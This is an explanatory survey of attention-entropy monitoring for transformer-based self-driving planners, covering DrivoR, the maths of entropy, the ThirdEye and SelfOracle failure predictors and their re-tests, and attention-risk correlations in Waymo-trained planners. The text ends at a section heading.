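# Attention-entropy monitoring as a runtime safety check for autonomous driving planners

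## Attention, entropy and runtime monitors: the background

Attention-entropy monitoring is a proposed safety check for self-driving vehicles whose planner is a transformer. The planner is the part of the driving system that outputs the intended path or controls. A transformer is a neural network that combines the pieces of its input by giving each piece a numerical weight. These attention weights lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1, and change with every scene. Their Shannon entropy is a single number that is low when a few pieces hold most of the weight and high when the weight is spread out. The monitor would compute this number while the vehicle drives and raise an alarm when it takes a value that has tended to precede bad plans.

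Attention entropy is appealing largely for practical reasons: the planner already computes the attention weights, so the check needs neither a second network nor another sensor. Experiments are needed to determine whether entropy gives a usable warning, and the results depend on which weights are used, what entropy can measure, and how success is defined.

### From camera images to a trajectory

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a planner that computes attention weights and was developed mainly at the Paris laboratory valeo.ai. It takes in four camera images (front, front left, front right and back) and the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and driving command, and returns a path.

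An encoder first cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Four cameras yield about 16,000 tokens, too many to process efficiently for every possible path, so DrivoR adds 16 extra tokens per camera, called registers, which don't correspond to any patch. As the encoder's layers mix information, the registers take in information from the patches. The planner then discards the patch tokens and keeps the 64 registers as its description of the scene. On a validation set, this compressed version scored 90.0 out of 100 for driving quality, only slightly below the 90.2 scored by a version that kept all 16,000 tokens.

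The trajectory decoder then starts from 64 learned vectors, called queries, one for each candidate path, and adds the vehicle's own state to them. In each of four layers, the queries exchange information with one another and then draw information from the 64 scene tokens. A small network converts each query into a series of positions and headings. Training corrects only the candidate closest to the path a human drove, which leaves the other 63 free to differ from it. This variety raised the score from 80.1 with a single candidate to 90.0 with 64, but doubling the number to 128 brought no further improvement.

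A separate scoring decoder then judges the candidates. It encodes each finished path afresh, compares it with the scene tokens, and predicts six sub-scores, having learned to imitate an oracle scorer supplied with the training data. In the version for the NAVSIM-v1 benchmark, which tests plans against recorded scenes, five of the six count towards the total:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

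NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision (the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current velocity), EP for progress and C for comfort. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a predicted NC score of zero rules out a candidate, however smooth and quick it is. The vehicle follows the candidate with the highest total.

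Kirby and colleagues found that the trajectory decoder attended mostly to the front camera, even for left turns, while the scoring decoder shifted to the left or rear camera depending on how sharp the path was and whether it risked a collision. Monitors reading different decoders would therefore report different numbers for the same plan.

DrivoR's results also give a reason to want a monitor. On NAVSIM-v1, where other road users do not react to the vehicle, it scored 93.7 against 94.8 for the human driver, and extra synthetic training scenes raised its score to 94.6. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator where the planner's output moves the vehicle and so changes the next camera images, its average road completion over 345 scenarios was 49.8 out of 100, the best of the four planners compared. Some of the drop comes from unfamiliar scenery, since DrivoR was not trained on the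 simulator's images, but a vehicle on the road also encounters unfamiliar scenery.

### How a transformer computes attention weights

The mechanism dates from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built the first transformer for machine translation. Each token supplies two vectors, a key and a value. The part of the network that is gathering information supplies a query. For a query q and N tokens with keys k₁ to k_N, the weight on token j is

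aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors, counted in components, and the sum runs over all N tokens. The product q·kⱼ is large when query and key match. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1; the whole operation is called the softmax. The output is the weighted sum of the values, a₁v₁ + … + a_N v_N, so a token with weight 0.5 contributes half of its value vector.

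Dividing by √d affects entropy. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it, vectors with many components would produce large products and push the softmax into a region where training barely changes it. In that region, one token also receives nearly all the weight. Doubling a query vector likewise enlarges the products, which concentrates the weights without changing the ranking of the tokens. Entropy therefore partly measures the scale of a network's internal vectors, which training determines and which may have little to do with the road.

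A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned versions of the queries, keys and values. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Self-attention takes its queries and keys from the same set of tokens, while cross-attention applies a decoder's queries to tokens from an encoder, as DrivoR does to relate its candidate paths to the scene.

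A planner therefore has no single attention entropy. With two decoders of four layers and 64 queries each, DrivoR produces 512 sets of cross-attention weights per head for every plan, not counting those from the self-attention layers or the encoder. Computing their entropies takes little time compared with running the encoder, which accounts for 107 of the 110 milliseconds that Kirby and colleagues measured for a full pass. Choosing which entropies to use is harder, because an encoder weight refers to a patch, and so to a place in the image, whereas a decoder weight refers to a register, which blends many places.

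Some of the information that shapes a plan also bypasses the attention weights over the scene. DrivoR adds the vehicle's own state directly to the queries, and each layer passes its input forward alongside its output, so speed and driving command can affect the final path regardless of where the attention falls. *Driving on Memory* (2026), a follow-up to DrivoR, includes a control that skips the cross-attention layers and plans from the vehicle's state alone. Such a planner has no attention over the scene to monitor, but it may still have some success on a benchmark. In the comparison by Kirby and colleagues, a simple network that sees only the vehicle's state scores 65.6 on NAVSIM-v1. Researchers also disagree about how far attention weights show what a planner relies on.

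Older driving papers sometimes use "attention" to mean something other than softmax weights. In *Perceive, Attend, and Drive*, Wei, Ren and colleagues (2020) trained a planner with a learned attention mask that switches each location on a bird's-eye map on or off. The mask left about 95% of the map off, cut computation by roughly 80% and improved the planning metrics relative to the same network without it. But its entries are zeros and ones that do not sum to 1. If they were normalized to sum to 1, every open cell would have equal weight, and the entropy would be the logarithm of the number of open cells. It would therefore measure only the size of the open area. Results about such masks do not carry over to softmax weights.

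### Shannon entropy, with four tokens

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced entropy as a measure of the average information in a message drawn from a set of possible messages. For probabilities p₁ to p_N it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Attention entropy applies the entropy formula to attention weights as though they were probabilities, which is arithmetically valid because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), a paper on language models, gives the usual interpretation that high entropy means a wide context contributes to the result, while low entropy means only a few tokens contribute.

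The entropy H is highest, at log N, when all N weights are equal. Dividing H by log N gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 (all weight on one token) to 1 (equal weight on all tokens).

Suppose a planner sees a scene of four tokens.

| Token | Even weights | Mostly pedestrian | Mostly billboard | Pedestrian and billboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
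| Parked car | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lane marking | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

When attention is spread evenly over four tokens, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits. When one token holds 0.97, it contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04 bits, and the other three contribute 0.01 × 6.64 each, or about 0.20 bits together. The total is about 0.24 bits whether the 0.97 falls on the pedestrian or the billboard, because the formula adds the same four terms in a different order. Entropy measures only how concentrated attention is, so a planner fixed on a billboard while someone steps off the kerb has the same attention entropy as one fixed on the person.

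Attention entropy also doesn't measure distance. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) measures how far a head's attention reaches across an image separately from how selective it is, since a head can attend only to nearby patches and still spread its weight evenly among them.

### Choices that change the number

Normalising allows comparison between scenes with different numbers of tokens. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, compares inputs of 4 and 35 blocks, whose maximum entropies differ by a factor of about 2.6. The same problem arises in a planner that receives one token per detected road user, because the number of tokens grows with traffic. DrivoR always has 64 scene tokens and a maximum entropy of 6 bits, so for its decoders normalising only changes the scale. Normalising also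 does not remove every effect of size. If one of 64 tokens holds 0.97 of the attention and the others share the rest evenly, the normalised entropy is 0.06, half the value in the four-token example, although the leading token has the same weight in both.

Averaging attention weights across heads before computing entropy can give a very different result from averaging the heads' entropies. If one head puts 0.97 of its weight on the pedestrian and another puts 0.97 on the billboard, each has an entropy of 0.24 bits, so their average entropy is also 0.24 bits. Averaging the weights first gives 1.14 bits (the last column of the table), a moderate spread that neither head has. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* calls this order incorrect when the weights come from different inputs, since averaging first can only raise the entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a paper on language models,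 averages the weights over the heads of a layer before taking the entropy, and also tests variants restricted to the largest weights or to the first 256 positions. All of these definitions are usable, but a threshold set under one is meaningless under another.

Transformers also tend to put attention weight on a token that carries little content, called an attention sink. In the language model LLaMA-8B, *Contribution Weights* (2026) measured an average entropy of 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it, so attention that looked concentrated was quite broad across the other tokens. Vision transformers have sinks too, and Kirby and colleagues note that researchers first introduced registers to deal with them.

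DrivoR suggests that entropy can also be distorted in the opposite direction. Its front-camera registers specialise, with one following the vehicle ahead and another the traffic lights, while all but one of its back-camera registers collapse to nearly the same vector. Nearly identical tokens have nearly identical keys, so a query gives them nearly identical weights. A query that attends to the back-camera registers may therefore spread its weight over about 15 copies of the same information, which can raise entropy by as much as 3.9 bits while adding almost nothing to the output.

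### Attention entropy, output entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Output entropy is a closer measure of a planner's uncertainty than attention entropy. It is the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Suppose a van blocks the lane, and passing on the left and waiting behind it each have a probability of one half. The output entropy is 1 bit, but the attention entropy may be near 0 because almost all the attention is on the van. The reverse can happen on an empty motorway, where attention is spread over the road, sky and barriers but every candidate goes straight ahead. DrivoR gives its 64 candidates scores rather than probabilities, so an engineer would have to convert the scores to probabilities before computing output entropy.

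Output entropy in turn mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an unpredictable world. For example, a pedestrian waiting at a kerb may cross or stay, and even a planner trained on a million such pedestrians cannot predict which with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the planner has learned, as when it encounters a horse-drawn carriage and its training data contained none. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether more data or a better model could in principle reduce them, and treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible within the chosen modelling framework.

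Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on what information the predictor has. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, so the uncertainty in this standard example of randomness can become epistemic. Similarly, a planner that received only the pedestrian's box and velocity would have to treat the crossing as random, while one that saw the person's head turn might not. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, adds that researchers disagree even about how to classify errors that arise because a model is too simple for its task.

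The entropy of a model's prediction after a given amount of training measures its total uncertainty. The entropy that would remain after unlimited training data is the irreducible (aleatoric) part, and the difference is the epistemic part, which more data could remove. Nobody has unlimited data, so practitioners use estimates, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the popular ones conflate several distinct quantities. It also argues that it is misleading to assume, as is common, that only epistemic uncertainty grows as inputs move away from the training data.

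None of these definitions includes attention entropy. An unpredictable pedestrian might well concentrate a planner's attention, and a strange object might concentrate or scatter it. Only experiments on each planner can show whether the spread of its attention is linked to the risk of a bad plan.

### The parts of a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates, unlike tests that engineers run before release. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) describes it as a safety component that sits close to the function it monitors, detects hazardous errors and alerts the wider system. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) adds corrective action to the monitor's role. It also notes that traditional monitors check a system's decisions and often assume that its perception of its surroundings is correct. Monitoring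 a network's internal values is meant to avoid that assumption.

Such a monitor has five parts. The signal is the data it uses, such as the cross-attention weights in the last layer of a trajectory decoder. The score reduces the signal to one number, such as normalised entropy averaged over heads. The threshold separates acceptable scores from suspicious ones, and both its value and the side that counts as suspicious have to come from data. The alarm goes off when the score crosses the threshold, perhaps only after it has stayed on the suspicious side for several frames in a row. The response is what the vehicle does next, such as slowing down. A weakness in any one part, such as a badly chosen threshold, can make the monitor poor even if the other parts are good.

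Engineers can judge a monitor by comparing its alarms with what happened. In a hypothetical example, an engineer divides a set of drives into 1,000 time windows, 20 of which lead to a failure.

| | Failure follows | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real failures for which the alarm comes in time, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe windows with an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Some studies count whole episodes instead of windows, so their rates are not comparable with these. Precision is the share of alarms that precede a real failure, here 16 of 65, or about 25%, so most alarms are false even though the monitor detects most failures.

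All three figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.6 and three safe cases score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. A value well below 0.5 means that safe cases tend to score higher, and the signal may still be useful if reversed. Because the AUROC covers every threshold, it can make a monitor look good even if it separates the cases well only at false-alarm rates too high for any vehicle.

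None of these measures distinguishes a missed pedestrian from a missed traffic cone. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) raises this objection to recall and precision. It also counts unnecessary interventions as a separate problem because each one takes a working component out of use. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes measuring three quantities: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains despite it, and the availability the system loses. Under this scheme, the 49 false alarms in the table could outweigh the 16 correct ones or hardly matter, depending on whether the vehicle responds by stopping hard or slowing slightly.

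## ThirdEye: predicting simulator failures from saliency maps

ThirdEye, a forerunner of attention-entropy monitoring, is a tool that turns a driving network's internal response to each camera image into a warning score. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reported that the tool predicted up to 98% of failures in a driving simulator, up to three seconds ahead. The result is now mainly of historical interest. The test used DAVE-2 as the planner, a network that NVIDIA published in 2016. Its five convolutional and five fully connected layers turn a forward camera's image into a steering angle between −25° and +25° to keep the car in its lane.

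DAVE-2 has no attention weights; its convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in every image. The paper's "attention maps" are attribution maps, or saliency maps, which are computed from gradients and show how much each part of an input influenced the output. ThirdEye therefore provides evidence on whether a network's internals can be used to predict failures, but not on whether softmax weights or their entropy can.

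### From a camera frame to an alarm

For an image x and a network f, the map gives pixel p the value

hₚ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xₚ

which is the rate at which the steering angle changes when that pixel changes slightly. A high value marks a pixel to which the steering is sensitive. Sensitivity is only a rough guide to reliance, since a lane line so clear that small changes make no difference to the steering can have a gradient near zero.

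Raw gradients fluctuate sharply between almost identical images. ThirdEye smooths them with a method called SmoothGrad, which makes n copies of the frame, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps:

ĥ(x) = (1/n) · [h(x + noise₁) + … + h(x + noiseₙ)]

Stocco and colleagues used 20 copies and a noise level of 20%. In their example from normal driving, the averaged map has two bright clusters along the edges of the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the brightness has moved to the background.

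They then tried three ways of reducing a map to one number. The first is its average intensity. The second, the frame-change score, is the average difference between one map and the next, on the assumption that frequent changes indicate that the network is uncertain. The third is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers (here two) and rebuilds the input from them. They trained it only on maps of normal driving, so a large error means the map is unfamiliar.

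None of the three scores is an entropy. Entropy depends on each pixel's share of the total brightness, so doubling every value doubles the average intensity but leaves the entropy unchanged. Gathering all the brightness into a single pixel reduces the entropy to zero without changing the average. The printed formula for the frame-change score adds signed differences, so it equals the change in average intensity, and a bright cluster that jumped from the lane to a billboard would score zero. The software may use absolute differences instead, because the next step needs positive values.

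That next step groups the scores into windows of about a second and keeps either the maximum or the mean of each. ThirdEye fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive quantities, to the window scores from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold at the distribution's 95th percentile. About 5% of normal windows should exceed the threshold, causing about three false alarms a minute with one-second windows.

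This procedure assumes that the score rises before a failure. For average intensity, this contradicts the paper's reasoning that bad driving produces scattered, dimmer maps. The score still detected 89% of failures, so either the maps grew brighter before failures or the maximum captured brief spikes in brightness in maps that were dimmer overall, but Stocco and colleagues do not establish which.

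### SelfOracle and the two kinds of failure

The Gamma threshold comes from SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that served as the baseline for ThirdEye. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained an autoencoder on camera images from normal driving. While the car drives, the autoencoder rebuilds each new image, and the score is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The autoencoder rebuilds images like those in its training data almost exactly, but does poorly on an image of a snowstorm.

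A Gamma distribution suits this score because the sum of the squared errors roughly follows one when the error at each pixel is roughly normally distributed. In one example, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The 95th percentile is near 0.056 and the 99th near 0.065. An engineer who will accept alarms in 1% of normal windows sets the threshold at 0.065. ThirdEye uses the same distribution on the weaker grounds that its scores are also positive.

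Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three driving networks on three tracks, and their results show that a threshold fitted to sunny driving keeps its intended false-alarm rate only in sunny conditions. At the 5% setting, the version that detected the most failures raised alarms in 4.6% of windows on normal laps, close to the target. On laps with altered light or weather, it raised them in 11.9% of the windows that did not lead to a failure. The 1% setting lowered these rates to 0.2% and 5.2%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 77% to 56%.

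SelfOracle uses only the image, which limits the failures it can predict. Stocco and colleagues separate failures caused by unfamiliar input, such as heavy snow for a network trained in sunshine, and failures caused by a faulty model that handles ordinary images badly. In one example of the second kind, a damaged version of DAVE-2 misses a right-hand bend on a sunny day and drives straight off the road. The images look like the training images until the car has left the road, so SelfOracle's error crosses the threshold only then. ThirdEye's frame-change score spikes a few seconds earlier because its gradients come from the damaged network itself.

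### The 2022 test

Stocco and colleagues ran both monitors on 71 laps in a teaching simulator from the online school Udacity. The car drove at a constant 30 miles per hour, and a failure meant leaving the track. Of these laps, 21 had severe weather or darkness, 30 had rain, fog or snow at ten levels of intensity with no change in lighting, and 20 had sunny weather with damaged networks. The damaged networks came from DeepCrime, a tool that plants realistic faults such as wrongly labelled training data or a poor learning rate. The team left out networks so badly damaged that they failed from the start of the lap.

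The laps produced 349 failures, about two thirds of them from damaged networks. For each failure, the monitor had to raise an alarm in a one-second window placed one, two or three seconds beforehand. Earlier work with the simulator had judged three seconds enough to avoid a failure at that speed. The results below, for the frame-change score and SelfOracle, use the maximum score in each window and are averaged over the three warning times.

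| Test laps | ThirdEye: detection rate | ThirdEye: precision | ThirdEye: F3 | SelfOracle: detection rate | SelfOracle: precision | SelfOracle: F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 30% | 80% | 87% | 23% | 33% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 80% | 98% | 23% | 69% |
| Damaged network | 100% | 69% | 96% | 74% | 48% | 69% |
| Average | 99% | 44% | 85% | 86% | 31% | 57% |

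F3 combines the detection rate R and the precision P in one figure:

F3 = 10·P·R / (9·P + R)

F3 is one of a family of measures in which a number β sets how much more detection counts than precision. Here β is 3, and the 9 in the formula is β squared. A monitor with 99% detection and 44% precision has an F3 of 88%. If the two values are swapped, F3 falls to 47%. (The table's average is 85% because it is the mean of the three F3 scores above it.) Stocco and colleagues justify the weighting on the grounds that a missed failure can lead to a crash, whereas a false alarm annoys the driver.

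The weighting also means that F3 penalizes false alarms only lightly. If a fifth of all windows precede a failure, a monitor that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F3 of 71%. ThirdEye's average precision was 44%, so more than half of its alarms were false, and in severe weather seven out of ten were.

SelfOracle's F3 of 33% in the table looks wrong, since a precision of 23% and a detection rate of 87% give about 68%. Using 68% instead would raise SelfOracle's average from 57% to about 69% and shrink ThirdEye's lead from 28 points to 16. The lead comes mostly from the damaged networks, as expected from the argument about faulty models. Even there, SelfOracle detected 97% of failures one second ahead, perhaps because the car was already drifting and the view had begun to change. At three seconds, its detection rate fell to 54%, while ThirdEye's stayed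 at 100%.

The choice between maximum and mean mattered more than the choice of score. The three scores reached an average F3 of 83%, 85% and 85% with the maximum, but only 47%, 61% and 53% with the mean. The warning signs were evidently short spikes, which averaging smooths out.

### Was it predicting failures or recognising bad conditions?

ThirdEye's detection rate hardly changed with the warning time: it was 100% one second before a failure and 98% three seconds before. A signal of an approaching failure should be weaker further ahead of it. For the damaged networks, Stocco and colleagues attribute the stability to persistently high uncertainty inside the network. If so, the score was detecting a damaged network more than the approach of any particular failure. Stocco and Calzana had raised a similar caution about SelfOracle, whose performance remained surprisingly good six seconds ahead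 on tracks where the bad weather was designed to build up gradually.

A monitor that recognises bad conditions is still useful, because a car that cannot handle snow should not drive in it. But an alarm that sounds throughout a lap will precede every failure on that lap without indicating when the vehicle should brake.

Stocco and colleagues are inconsistent about where they counted false alarms. They write in one place that false positives come from normal laps, and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. An alarm that never stopped in snow would lose no precision under the first reading, but under the second it would be wrong in every stretch between failures.

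The number of failures also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because about 230 of the 349 came from 20 laps in which the same faulty network failed repeatedly on the same track.

### The 2024 re-test

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which shares two authors with ThirdEye, later used the same simulator and sets of recorded laps to compare ThirdEye and SelfOracle with two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty from its output. A deep ensemble trains several copies of DAVE-2 from different random starting points and uses the variance of their steering angles as its score. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by running it dozens of times per frame, each time with a random selection of its units switched off.

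They also corrected a timing error in the 2022 study, which had treated 15 frames as one second on every lap even though different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues worked out each lap's actual rate, which left an evaluation set of 265 failures. They tried several thresholds and reported each method's results at its best one, so all their figures are somewhat optimistic. The average F3 scores changed as follows.

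| Test laps | ThirdEye, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2024 | Ensemble of ten, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 80% | 66% | 33% | 92% | 87% |
| Milder weather | 80% | 47% | 69% | 76% | 93% |
| Damaged network | 96% | 84% | 69% | 57% | 95% |
| Average | 85% | 66% | 57% | 75% | 92% |

ThirdEye no longer led SelfOracle overall. Its average precision fell to 24%, compared with 60% for SelfOracle, although its detection rate was still higher, at 88% compared with 79%. Part of SelfOracle's gain comes from a stricter threshold, set at the 99th percentile of normal driving instead of the 95th. On faulty models, ThirdEye still beat SelfOracle by 27 points.

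Ensembles did better than both. Five networks reached an average F3 of 90% and fifty reached 94%, while Monte Carlo dropout reached at most 76%, about the same as SelfOracle. The best ensemble's F3 was 16% lower with three seconds' warning than with one, a decline expected of a real failure signal.

For the ensembles that succeeded on the damaged networks, Grewal and colleagues trained new, undamaged copies of DAVE-2 and appear to have scored them on images recorded while a damaged network was steering. If so, the disagreement was among sound networks given images from road positions that the faulty network had driven into. The camera images would then have contained a warning of these failures that SelfOracle's reconstruction error detected poorly, and access to the faulty network's internals may be less necessary than the ThirdEye study suggested.

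ThirdEye is also slow. Stocco and colleagues had dismissed rival methods that use information from inside the network, including uncertainty measures, as generally requiring a great deal of computation. When Grewal and colleagues timed the methods on an ordinary processor, an ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, SelfOracle took 12.8, and ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. If that comparison is with the ensemble of five, ThirdEye takes about a quarter of a second per frame. SmoothGrad's 20 gradient computations take up most of that time.

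Neither overhead carries over directly to a current planner. At DrivoR's 110 milliseconds a pass, 20 passes in sequence would take 2.2 seconds before computing any gradients, though running them in parallel would shorten this. An ensemble of five would multiply DrivoR's computation by five, whereas each copy of DAVE-2 takes up only 4.7 megabytes and needs very little computation. Attention entropy's one clear advantage over every monitor in this comparison is that it needs no extra pass.

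### Other traffic, and simpler baselines

Neither study included another road user. The car could fail only by leaving the empty track, and the only planner was a small network that steers at constant speed. Collisions with other vehicles are a different problem, because every image can look ordinary until another car cuts in.

A test in *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) suggests that monitors of this type may struggle in traffic. The study ran Apollo, Baidu's full driving system, in the CARLA simulator with a monitor that follows SelfOracle's principle but reconstructs the messages passed between Apollo's modules instead of camera images. It did not test ThirdEye itself. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of safe frames, the monitor flagged 11% of the frames in the last three seconds before a collision on a motorway where other vehicles cut in, and 23% at an intersection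 without protected turns. The AUROC was 0.58 on the motorway, little better than chance, and 0.71 at the intersection.

The same monitor caught 96% of the motorway collisions when one flagged frame anywhere in a run counted as a detection, but 72% when Cheng and colleagues required three flagged frames in a row. ThirdEye's test was stricter than accepting one flagged frame anywhere, because the alarm had to fall in a particular second and the threshold accounted for the maximum over each window. But a single spike still counted as a detection, and the ThirdEye study includes no results for alarms that had to persist.

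The 2022 and 2024 comparisons also omit an obvious, simpler baseline for a lane-keeping network: how abruptly the steering angle changes from one frame to the next, which takes one subtraction per frame to compute. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that simple baselines outperformed monitors that read the internal features of two networks, VAD (which plans a path from camera images) and LaneSegNet (which draws a map of the lanes). Those baselines used only the visible state of the vehicle and the networks' own predictions, and adding the internal features to them brought no statistically clear gain.

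## Attention entropy and collision risk in planners trained on Waymo data

The ThirdEye tests left open whether attention entropy changes with danger. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) studied this using traffic from real roads. They measured how three planners, identical in design but trained with different rewards, spread their attention as collision risk changed. Attention to other road users usually rose with risk. Entropy rose too, but other factors changed it far more.

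### Three planners and a risk score

The planners run in a simulation framework that Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues describe in *V-Max* (2025). It replays traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of drives recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Each scenario lasts nine seconds. The first second replays the recording, and for the other eight the planner sets the vehicle's acceleration and steering ten times a second. The simulator supplies exact positions and speeds, so object-detection errors cannot occur. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does.

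The planners learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each reward in the table includes all the terms of the one above it. The last column gives the share of scenarios that each type of planner finishes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light.

| Planner | Reward terms | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light | 96.7% |
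| Minimal | adds −0.2 for leaving the route and +0.2 for progress | 97.3% |
| Complete | adds +0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding and a penalty of up to 0.2 for a short time to collision | 97.4% |

At every step the planner receives 280 tokens in five categories: 200 for road points, 40 for other road users (the eight nearest, each at five recent moments), 25 for traffic lights (five lights at five moments), 10 for points along the route and 5 for the vehicle's own recent states. Sixteen learned queries gather information from these tokens by cross-attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the attention weights over queries and heads, then summed them within each category. Like averaging over heads alone, averaging first can hide differences in focus between queries.

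Their risk score comes from the positions and speeds in the simulator, not from the planner. For another road user j, the time to collision is

TTC(j) = (dⱼ − gⱼ) / max(cⱼ, ε)

where dⱼ is the distance between the two centres, gⱼ the minimum safe separation given the sizes of both, cⱼ the closing speed, and ε a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The risk R uses the shortest of these times, in seconds:

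R = 1 − min TTC / 3, limited to the range 0 to 1

If the vehicle is travelling at 15 metres a second, 10 metres behind a car travelling at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is two seconds and R is 0.33. If the time to collision is one second, R is 0.67.

The printed formula for closing speed is (v − vⱼ)·cos Δθⱼ, where v and vⱼ are the two speeds and Δθⱼ appears to be the difference between the headings. This works for a car ahead in the same lane. But for a car crossing at a right angle, the cosine is zero, so R is zero even just before impact. R is also zero for an oncoming car at the same speed, although the two cars are approaching each other at twice that speed. The software may treat these cases differently. As printed, the score mostly measures how quickly the vehicle is catching up with slower traffic going the same way.

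### Correlation within episodes and across them

For each scenario, Benabdelouahad and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between risk and the share of attention on other road users. This measure compares ranks, so it is +1 if the riskier of any two moments always has more attention, −1 if it always has less, and near 0 if there is no consistent order. They kept only scenarios in which the standard deviation of R exceeded 0.2, which left 31 of 50 for the complete planner. The average correlation over these was +0.291, with a 95% interval from 0.125 to 0.442. When they pooled all 3,676 time steps from the 50 scenarios, the correlation was only +0.088.

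Pooling the drives mixes changes during a drive with differences between drives. Suppose that on a busy street risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while attention to other road users rises from 8% to 10%, and that on a motorway risk rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while attention rises from 3% to 5%. The rank correlation is +1 within each drive but −0.6 across all four points, because the motorway has more risk and less attention throughout. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) constructs a similar case with ten people measured five times each, where the correlation is 0.96 within individuals but 0.13 between their averages. In the Waymo scenarios, the 19 drives with nearly constant risk weaken the pooled correlation further because they add time steps but almost no change in risk.

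Averaging correlations needs some care because the scale is compressed near its ends: the step from 0.90 to 0.95 reflects a much larger change in the strength of a relationship than the step from 0.10 to 0.15. The Fisher z-transform stretches the ends before averaging:

z = artanh ρ = ½ · ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

The inverse function, tanh, then converts the average z back to a correlation. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 become z values of 1.47 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.79, which converts back to 0.66, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. For n independent observations, z also has a known variance of about 1/(n − 3), whatever the true correlation.

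The within-episode correlation is the right measure of whether attention follows risk during a drive. But the differences between scenes that lower the pooled correlation would also make alarms less reliable in a monitor that uses one fixed threshold for every scene. The monitor could instead compare each value with the recent average for the same drive, but nobody has tested that on these planners. A monitor also could not leave out drives with steady risk, which the study identified only after they had finished, and those drives might cause many of its false alarms.

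Benabdelouahad and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the correlation arises simply because more vehicles are nearby at risky moments. Controlling for the number of road users lowered one version of the correlation only from 0.262 to 0.247. The shift in attention is small in absolute terms. In the 16 scenarios where the correlation exceeded 0.3, the complete planner's attention to other road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. That is a relative increase of about three quarters, but the team selected these scenarios for their strong correlation, so the typical increase must be smaller.

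### An entropy difference of 0.033 bits

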